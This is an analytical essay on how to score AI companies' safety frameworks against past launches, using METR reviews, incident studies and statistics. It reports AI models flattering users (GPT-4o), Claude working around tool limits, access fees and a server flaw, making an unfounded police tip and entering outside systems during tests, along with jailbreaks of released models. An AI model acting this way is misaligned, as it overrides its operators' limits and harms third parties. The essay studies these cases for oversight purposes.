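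Some promises are so loosely worded that nobody could show a company had broken them. For example, OpenAI says it will work with third parties to evaluate a model "when available and feasible" if "we deem" that a deployment warrants deeper testing.

Suppose OpenAI released a High model with no outside tests. It could say that it had not thought deeper testing was warranted, so the promise never applied. If a leaked memo showed otherwise, it could say that no suitable tester was available, or that testing was not feasible in the time it had. A critic could argue that these were bad decisions, but not that OpenAI had broken the promise, because the promise leaves each decision to OpenAI and sets no standard for it.

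A checkable version might read: "Before releasing any High model, we will give at least one outside organisation ten working days to test it, and name that organisation in the system card." Anyone who read the card could see whether OpenAI had named a tester, and the tester could confirm the dates.

A company can act on a promise even when it is vague. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI gave early access to the American centre and the UK AI Security Institute. The British testers took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards that works on many different requests. OpenAI's own recruits found six more in 1,375 hours. The company decided not to delay the launch over the jailbreaks its recruits found, because it had other layers of protection. No number of jailbreaks would clearly violate the framework's "sufficiently minimize" standard.

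Loose wording can also make it hard to show that a company kept a promise. If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's August 2026 pause on Astra covered only internal work that did not meet its stricter controls. OpenAI arguably did more than it had promised by acting before it was sure the model had reached Critical. But once testing confirmed the rating, further work was allowed only if those controls met a Critical standard, which the framework leaves OpenAI to define.

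Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who defends flexible rules on the grounds that AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to specify the best standards. But flexible rules also let a company satisfy the law with a document that is nearly impossible to violate. Gallagher says this of Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53, which defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's more detailed commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Gallagher says is not legally binding. An auditor could therefore find that Anthropic had fully complied with the law without checking its most important promises.

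### What METR found with inside access

Several of these disputes depend on facts that only the company knows. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports show how helpful access to internal information can be, although they examine the company's reasoning about risk, not whether it kept its promises at a particular launch.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) judged that the evidence did not support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said that Anthropic had considered only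 full automation and had overlooked the danger that a model could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. But this evidence appeared after the model's release. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone.

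An evidence freeze would therefore have changed the verdict, because a rater limited to the February report would have marked Anthropic's conclusion as unsupported. That would have been a fair judgement of the argument, even though later evidence favoured the conclusion.

METR used some material that was never public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists an internal review of the report, results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research, the survey questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response to METR's criticisms, so it published one review of the original and another of the expected changes. Someone who scores Anthropic from the revised report could miss the faults that METR found.

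### When the public and private versions differ

By its next Risk Report, in August, Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research. To meet the new threshold, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also plausibly be the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

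In the public report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

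METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of 15 July, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A rater with only the public report would have recorded that Anthropic was below a factor of two, while one with the private report would have recorded that Anthropic was unsure.

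METR published a longer study on the same day in November. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. METR's main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, but the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about task difficulty.

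Even this much access did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold of a twofold speed-up. METR also measured the speed-up against the average rate of progress over a fixed period, whereas the threshold uses the fastest sustained rate before AI had much effect. If progress was unusually fast for part of that period, the speed-up as the threshold defines it would be smaller than the one METR measured. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

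Readers cannot check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to share its overall conclusions about risk and say where the redactions mattered. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

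Anthropic's reason is credible, and keeping such methods from spreading may also be good for safety. But the best evidence of how fast AI is speeding up research is also what a competitor would most want.

Anthropic has allowed more openness on other subjects. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the redacted information was not important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions it identified. Scores based on public documents are therefore likely to be least reliable for automated AI research. Also, if a company ever vetoed the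 publication of a review, the public might never learn that the review existed.

### Scoring promises from public documents

Legal powers do not guarantee access either. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also says OpenAI told the office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

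Anyone who scores a past launch from public documents should have "cannot tell" as an option alongside "kept" and "broken", and should say which missing record would settle the question. For Deep Think, that record would be a dated log of which model was in use and which evaluations Google ran on it.

Suppose a company made 20 promises about a launch, and public documents show that it kept eight and broke two. Its rate of adherence could be as low as 40%, if it broke the other ten, or as high as 90%, if it kept them all. Counting the ten unknowns as kept rewards the company for vagueness and secrecy, while counting them as broken may punish it for withholding information it had good reason to protect. Publishing the whole range avoids both errors, and the width of the range shows how much the documents leave uncertain.

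## What have past launches shown that frameworks leave out?

A company can follow its safety framework exactly and still release something harmful, as the fictional company Larkfield did. To find real cases, reviewers can take a launch that caused trouble, assume the company followed its framework perfectly, and check whether any step would have stopped the launch or reduced the harm. If no step would have, the framework has a gap; otherwise, the problem lies in how the company carried it out.

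Testers who assume that the company followed its framework perfectly do not need to find out what it did, which outsiders often cannot establish. However, the method starts with launches that went wrong, so it can reveal a gap in the framework but cannot show how often the framework works.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

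OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

The update had been through OpenAI's usual launch review:

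| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing | Whether the model's behaviour feels right to experienced staff | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No launch test for sycophancy |
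| Frontier-risk tests, for potentially frontier models | Abilities such as cyberattacks and making bioweapons | None reported |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of this work was part of the launch review. The company launched because its metrics were good, despite the unease of a few testers, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

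### Running the framework on the update

OpenAI had published a new version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April, nine days before the rollout began. This version applies to an update only if the updated model might plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards reports don't address. Incremental updates count if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. If a model was below the High level, fine-tuned versions of it ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The April update mainly changed GPT-4o's personality, so OpenAI could reasonably have decided that the framework didn't apply.

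If OpenAI had applied the framework anyway, staff would have tested the model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Flattering people doesn't make a model better at any of these. The framework also lists five research categories, such as sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), that OpenAI studies but hasn't set thresholds for, and none of them covers flattery. With no threshold crossed, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could have recommended no further action, and the launch would have gone ahead.

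Extending the framework to every update would therefore not have closed the gap, because OpenAI's additional tests would all have been for other problems.

Critics had raised two relevant objections to the new version of the framework before the update came out. On 16 April, Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was unhappy that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Others objected to the removal of persuasion from the risks it covers.

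The old version probably wouldn't have stopped the update either. Agreeing with people is a different skill from changing their minds, and GPT-4o's Medium rating for persuasion was low enough for release. The old version would have blocked the update only if it raised that rating to High.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi made a broader criticism that fits the case better, arguing that it is a doomed approach to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail". The remark was mainly about AI autonomy, but it also applies here because OpenAI tracks a risk only if someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm. OpenAI already worried about sycophancy, but apparently nobody there had predicted that several promising changes would combine to produce it.

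After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch review and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It also said it would act on qualitative warnings even when user trials looked good, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These promises apply to the general launch review. OpenAI still tracks the same three areas under its Preparedness Framework, so a tester who scored only the framework would find the same gap today.

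It is also unclear whether the new review would have stopped the April update. The main warning was that some testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI has now committed to blocking launches based on such signals, but it did not specify how strong they must be. A sycophancy test would have helped more if OpenAI had set a passing score that the update would have fallen below.

### Grok's abusive posts and sexualised images

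In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on X, where users can address it in public. xAI apologised and blamed a change to code outside the underlying language model. It said outdated code had made Grok likely to echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones, for about 16 hours.

xAI had only a draft framework at the time, which dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Following it perfectly would not have prevented the posts. Adding abusive language to its list of risks might not have helped either, because the model could have passed a test before release and still misbehaved after the code around it changed. To close this gap, xAI would have had to repeat some of its tests whenever it changed that code or Grok's instructions, even if the model stayed the same.

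Around the start of 2026, X users had Grok edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or sexualised poses. xAI restricted the feature in January after regulators in several countries objected. The image tool was doing what users asked, so this time the cause was not a coding accident.

By then xAI had a final framework, but its threshold for catastrophic misuse was more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. The images did enormous harm to the people in them but fell far below that threshold. xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people, but the company had not built the product to enforce the ban. A tester who tried a few dozen obvious requests before launch would probably have found the problem.

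### Claude's actions on real websites

Some failures happen without a launch. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took on real systems. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used URL shorteners to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

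Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. In most cases, Claude could not finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks clearer limits on the tasks might have prevented some of this, but points out that people give models ambiguous tasks every day.

A release rule could not have prevented these actions, because Claude took them during tests and internal work. Some of the harm occurred during the tests that companies run to find out whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic's Risk Reports can cover models in internal use, but they assess catastrophic risk, and a false tip to the police is far less serious.

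Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers more serious cases, which had come to light earlier. On four occasions, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet. As is normal in such tests, Claude ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models.

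Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It found the fourth in August, after it noticed while preparing material for METR that the first search had missed a set of transcripts. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Anyone looking for gaps in frameworks depends on searches like these, which outsiders cannot run.

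Reporting laws would not necessarily make such cases public. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the legal definitions of an incident. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by harm that has already happened, such as a death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The website cases that Anthropic described don't seem to meet either definition. Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI.

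### Scoring 480 incidents against the rules

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, May 2026) examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, narrowed down from 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. It used automated text analysis to look for signs of compliance with nine provisions: two from the EU AI Act, five from a voluntary risk management framework by the US standards agency NIST, and two from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. For example, it searched for words about recalls, suspensions and shutdowns to code whether an organisation had withdrawn a system.

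In 77.1% of the incidents, Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of post-market monitoring, the tracking of a system's performance after release that Article 72 of the AI Act requires. In 57.5%, the organisation recalled, suspended or removed the system, though usually only after the harm. People outside the organisation, including journalists, users, researchers and regulators, discovered 95% of the incidents.

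The study is much weaker evidence of broken or inadequate rules than these numbers make it seem. Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems, and its duties had not taken effect when the study appeared, so none of the 480 incidents could have violated it. The NIST framework is voluntary and dates from 2023, three years after the earliest incidents. Applying a rule to older events is a sensible way to test whether it would have helped. Mumtaz and colleagues instead asked whether organisations had complied, and did not examine whether monitoring would have prevented the harm, which a search for gaps needs to establish.

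They also treated missing evidence differently for the two laws. For the AI Act, they counted an incident as non-compliant if the records showed no monitoring, although a company can monitor a product carefully without any journalist mentioning it. For the GDPR, they put 92.2% of the 219 relevant incidents in a separate category, "insufficient evidence", and called only 4.1% non-compliant. The difference between the results for the two laws may therefore come largely from how they coded missing evidence.

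Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of a data protection impact assessment in 99.6% of incidents. The GDPR requires this analysis before high-risk processing of personal data, but the requirement is not among the nine provisions for which they give a coding method. The percentage also seems to include 261 incidents to which they judged that the GDPR did not apply, because it matches 478 out of all 480 incidents but no whole number out of the remaining 219.

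Mumtaz and colleagues put most weight on a comparison between incidents that organisations detected themselves and those that outsiders found. They rated 21 of the 24 self-detected incidents (87.5%) at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 24 of the 456 that outsiders found (5.3%). The comparison is partly circular because they used the method of detection as part of the evidence for compliance. They acknowledge that the self-detected group is small and that the database probably misses problems that companies find and fix quietly.

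Data from inside companies suggest that the database misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% and automated monitors caught the rest. Many of those incidents may have been ordinary technical faults, so they are not directly comparable to the ones in the database.

Keyword searches can also misclassify a report. A story criticising a company for failing to monitor its chatbot may contain the same words as one describing good monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues left comparing the automated results with expert coding to future research. Experts could start by coding a random sample of perhaps 50 incidents without seeing the automated results.

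The sample also fits AI companies' frameworks poorly, because those frameworks are largely about misuse and Mumtaz and colleagues removed cases of malicious misuse. This filter would probably have excluded Grok's sexualised images.

### Anthropic's review of its own policy

A framework can also fail without an incident if it covers a risk but gives no clear answer about a particular model. Anthropic reported this problem in February 2026, when it replaced the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and reviewed how the policy had worked since 2023.

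Anthropic concluded that its Responsible Scaling Policy had made it build better safeguards. The policy's ASL-3 standard applied to models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. To meet it, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. It also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months.

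The capability thresholds worked less well. Anthropic found them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", though it had hoped that a model crossing one would be a clear signal to other companies and governments. In biology, its models now pass most of the tests that are quick and easy to run, so Anthropic can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

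This ambiguity is also a problem for the gap-finding method, because two people can follow the framework faithfully and disagree about which safeguards it requires. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution whenever it was unsure, but found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

Anthropic also gave as reasons for the rewrite that governments had moved slowly and that the safeguards for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic said that defining its future standards loosely enough to meet them easily would have gone against the spirit of the policy. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of nonbinding goals on which it grades its own progress.

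Critics see the new policy as weaker, including the expert on the Future of Life Institute's panel who said it had undermined safety frameworks generally. They are right about the wording, since a goal that Anthropic may miss is a weaker commitment than a condition it must meet before release. They can also cite Anthropic's review, in which the clearest reported success, the ASL-3 safeguards, came from a requirement the company had to meet to launch its models.

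Anthropic expects public goals to create similar pressure. The main test will be whether it still meets a goal when doing so would delay a profitable launch. But keeping the old rules would not have resolved the ambiguity, because a strict requirement does little to constrain a company that can plausibly say its model has not reached the threshold.

### Were frameworks meant to catch these harms?

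Companies can object that frameworks for catastrophic risk were never supposed to prevent flattery or offensive posts. OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set the threshold this high so that the worst risks would get the attention they deserve. Anthropic similarly excluded sycophancy from its 2025 pilot risk report, which dealt with sabotage by its models. A practical argument for such limits is that the people who assess biological weapons risk would have less time for that work if they also had to review the tone of every chatbot update.

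The objection largely excuses the Preparedness Framework for the GPT-4o update, but not OpenAI's other policies. OpenAI now manages persuasion partly through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI released a sycophantic model anyway because it had no launch test to enforce that guidance.

Critics can also reply that the same launch process failed. OpenAI tests for frontier risks in the same review as it tests personality and usefulness, and in April 2025 the company trusted favourable results over its testers' doubts. It could do the same under the framework, because if a model stays below the set scores on automated tests of dangerous abilities, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action instead of asking for a deeper investigation.

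This reply is somewhat persuasive, but OpenAI says it reviewed general behaviour less rigorously than the risks it tracks under the framework. One bad personality update is therefore only weak evidence that the company would miss a dangerous biological capability. It is better evidence about how OpenAI handles a conflict between test scores and expert judgement. A tester could look for the same kind of conflict in the records of OpenAI's frontier-risk decisions.

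The line between everyday and severe harm also depends on how many people use a product. If an update led to grave injury for one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, that would be 5,000 people, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. There is no evidence that the April update caused anything like this. OpenAI tracks a risk only if its severe harms would be immediate or could not feasibly be prevented, so harm that builds up slowly across millions of conversations could injure thousands of people without being tracked.

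The objection is weakest for Claude's actions. Getting around restrictions and entering other people's systems without permission are small-scale versions of a model escaping its developer's control, which is one of the catastrophes frameworks are supposed to prevent. A tester should count these cases as relevant to Anthropic's framework even though the website incidents did little damage. Grok's images did far more harm but fall outside the risks xAI's framework was written to address.

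## Can the scores separate launches that went badly from those that did not?

Nobody knows yet. No published study seems to have compared AI companies' safety scores with later incidents, or had independent raters score a sample of past releases to see whether the ones that went badly scored worse. Studying bad launches to find gaps in a framework can't answer the question, because it leaves out the launches that turned out fine. A proper test needs launches of both kinds, a definition of "went badly" that people accept, and far more releases than anyone has scored so far.

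### Twenty invented releases

Suppose raters apply a framework to 20 past releases, four of which did harm. The framework flags five as too risky to launch without more safeguards, including three of the four that did harm.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Total | 4 | 16 | 20 |

Four percentages describe this result:

- Sensitivity is the share of harmful releases that the framework flags: 3/4, or 75%.
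- Specificity is the share of harmless releases that it leaves alone: 14/16, or 87.5%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right: 3/5, or 60%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged releases that are harmless: 14/15, or 93%.

The sensitivity figure comes from only four releases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. The framework could therefore miss most harmful launches or almost none. The interval for specificity runs from about 62% to 98%.

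The framework is probably better than guesswork, though. Picking five of the 20 releases at random would catch at least three of the four harmful ones only about 3% of the time. This evidence is weaker if testers try many frameworks and report only the best. If twelve frameworks each independently flagged five releases at random, the chance that at least one would do this well is about 32%.

A framework may also sort releases into more than two groups. Suppose this one rates four of the 15 unflagged releases as "some concern", including the harmful one it missed. If testers count these as flags too, sensitivity rises to 100% but specificity falls to 11/16, or 69%. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the share of harmless releases flagged at every possible cutoff.

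The area under the ROC curve (AUC) combines all the cutoffs in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful release has a worse rating than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The invented set has 4 × 16 = 64 pairs. The harmful release has the worse rating in 53 of them and the two releases tie in nine, so the AUC is (53 + 4.5)/64 = 0.90.

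Anthropic had to choose a cutoff of this kind for the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of its most capable model in June 2026. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic blocked some cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through, with a much larger safety margin than for any earlier model. Wrongly holding back a model could delay a company by months, far longer than the few minutes a user loses when a request is wrongly blocked. A company choosing a release rule should therefore care most about accuracy at the cutoff it would actually use, which the AUC does not show.

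### When harmful launches are rare

One in five of the invented releases was harmful. If the true figure were one in 100, most flags would be wrong, even with the same sensitivity and specificity:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Suppose the share of releases that are harmful, *p*, is 1%. Out of 10,000 releases, 100 would be harmful, and the framework would flag 75 of them. It would also flag 12.5% of the 9,900 harmless releases, or about 1,238. Of the 1,313 flagged releases, 75, or about 6%, would be harmful. Because specificity is so uncertain, that share could be anywhere from about 2% to 30%, even if sensitivity were exactly 75%.

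A rule whose flags are correct only 6% of the time may still be worth having if a flag leads to another week of testing and the harm it could prevent is enormous. The same rule would be hard to justify if every flag meant cancelling the launch.

Testers may have no examples of releases that caused the catastrophes frameworks mainly address, in which case they can't calculate sensitivity. They can still estimate an upper limit on the risk with the rule of three. If something has not happened in *n* tries, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. After 50 releases without a catastrophe, the risk could still be about 6% per release. At that risk, the chance of 50 releases in a row without a catastrophe is 4.5% (0.94⁵⁰).

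Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 releases, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000. The rule also assumes that every release carries the same risk. Newer models can do much more than older ones, so a clean record among early chatbots is only weak evidence that it is safe to release a model that can break into a hardened browser.

### How many releases a useful test would need

The number of harmful releases in the sample limits how precisely testers can measure sensitivity. To estimate a sensitivity of about 75% to within a margin *d*, they need roughly 1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 / *d*² harmful releases.

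| Aim | Harmful releases needed | All releases, if 1 in 5 is harmful | All releases, if 1 in 100 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure sensitivity to within 20 points | 18 | 90 | 1,800 |
| Have an 80% chance of showing that the framework catches more than half | 30 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Measure sensitivity to within 10 points | 72 | 360 | 7,200 |

Testers can save work by scoring every known harmful release and a similar number of harmless ones. With 72 of each, they would score 144 releases and could measure sensitivity and specificity. They would have to get the positive predictive value another way, because they set the share of harmful releases at half. They would also have to match the two groups carefully, because if most of the harmful releases were agents from 2026 and most of the harmless ones were chatbots from 2023, a rule that flagged newer models would look accurate.

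These numbers hold only if the releases' outcomes are independent. Successive versions of one model share training data, safeguards and staff, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If releases come in families of *m* and their outcomes have a correlation of *ρ* within each family, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With five releases per family and a correlation of 0.3, the required number of harmful releases rises from 72 to about 158. Shanghai AI Lab's two exercises, the largest re-runs discussed so far, covered 31 models in total, counting both harmful and harmless ones.

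### What counts as a launch that went badly

Testers have to define a bad outcome before they see the scores, or they could choose the definition that makes the framework look best. Under each of the obvious definitions, whether a launch counts as bad depends partly on things other than how dangerous it was.

| Outcome | Number of users | Media attention | Reporting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged incidents | More users mean more failures at the same failure rate | Databases rely heavily on news stories | Databases and laws define incidents differently |
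| Rollbacks | A popular product reveals rare faults sooner | Bad press can force a company to act | A company may fix a fault without announcing it |
| Lawsuits | More users mean more possible claimants | Publicity attracts claimants and lawyers | A confidential settlement can hide the facts |
| Government orders | Officials have more reason to act on a widely used model | Coverage puts pressure on officials | Officials can act only on what they learn |
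| Expert judgement | Experts hear of more failures in popular products | Famous cases are easier to remember | Experts see mostly what companies disclose |

The number of users can affect incident counts more than any difference in safety does. Suppose two models each cause one serious failure per 10 million users. The one with 500 million users will cause about 50, and the one with 5 million will probably cause none. Dividing incidents by users corrects for this if the company publishes usage figures for each model, but it doesn't correct for reporters paying more attention to the better-known model.

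Incident databases also differ in what they count. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. They leave open whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Grok's sexualised images could count as one incident or thousands, and a correlation between scores and incidents could depend almost entirely on that choice.

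New reporting duties may also raise the number of reported incidents, even if models have become no worse. The EU AI Act, for example, gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. If testers compare launches from before and after such a duty takes effect, a rise in reported incidents may be partly due to the duty.

Sorting the reports is becoming easier. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* already breaks down logged incidents by developer and severity of harm. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that, after the team refined its instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the level of agreement between human raters on all five classification schemes in a pilot sample. AI could therefore label thousands of incidents cheaply, but unreported incidents would still be missing.

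Rollbacks partly measure a company's willingness to admit a mistake, although they look more objective. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, and a company that left a similar model in place would have no rollback counted against it.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) assembled the largest collection of such responses for *When AI Fails, What's Next?*. They took 9,705 entries from three incident repositories, with one media article for each, and used a language model to classify the responses reported in 6,893 of them. They added four types of response to an existing scheme: corrective actions and restrictions, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. Depending on the repository, 77% to 81% of the classified entries included at least one of these four types.

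These types of response are common enough for a statistical test, but combining them would be a mistake, since one company may have withdrawn a product and another may have denied that anything was wrong. Popchanovska and colleagues also warn that a reported response may be only an announcement. They did not check whether anyone carried it out or whether it reduced harm.

Lawsuits reveal facts that companies would not otherwise publish, but they arrive late and are hard to tie to one launch. The Future of Life Institute mentions a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in which the family alleges that the company removed safeguards over time. Even if a court agreed with the family, a tester would have to decide which of several releases went badly. A verdict is better evidence than a complaint, but waiting for verdicts would exclude most recent models.

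Expert judges can weigh the severity of a failure and allow for the number of users, but they may still disagree about what missing evidence means. When the Institute's panel assessed governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some members found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. Judges who know a launch's score may also let it influence their view of the outcome, so different people should score the launch and judge its outcome.

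### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The suspension of Fable 5 shows how hard it can be to tell from a government order whether a launch went badly. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Kahn (2026) reported that on 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to it. The order also covered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic had released to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

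The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and argued that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company later tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities and all could produce the same exploit code.

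The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic had promised in return to search for security weaknesses and fix them, tell officials about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests.

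This was clearly a bad launch if government action is the measure, because officials forced a new model offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic said it had received no report of a bypass that led to a harmful result, so the launch does not count as bad when judged by known harm. But the model had been available for only three days, which left little time for harm to appear.

The reason for the reversal is also unclear. Officials may have found a real weakness and had it fixed, or they may have corrected their own mistake. Most of the public detail about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing that evidence down. Anthropic did report one independent assessment, in which researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

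One disputed case like this can noticeably change the result of a small test. Suppose one of the 20 invented releases that testers had counted as harmless had received such an order, and the testers now count it as harmful. Sensitivity drops from 75% to 60% if the framework had cleared that release, or rises to 80% if the framework had flagged it.

Whether the government issues an order also depends on who is studying the model. Amazon had skilled researchers studying Fable 5, and the government learned what they had found. Officials might never have learned of the same weakness in a less prominent model.

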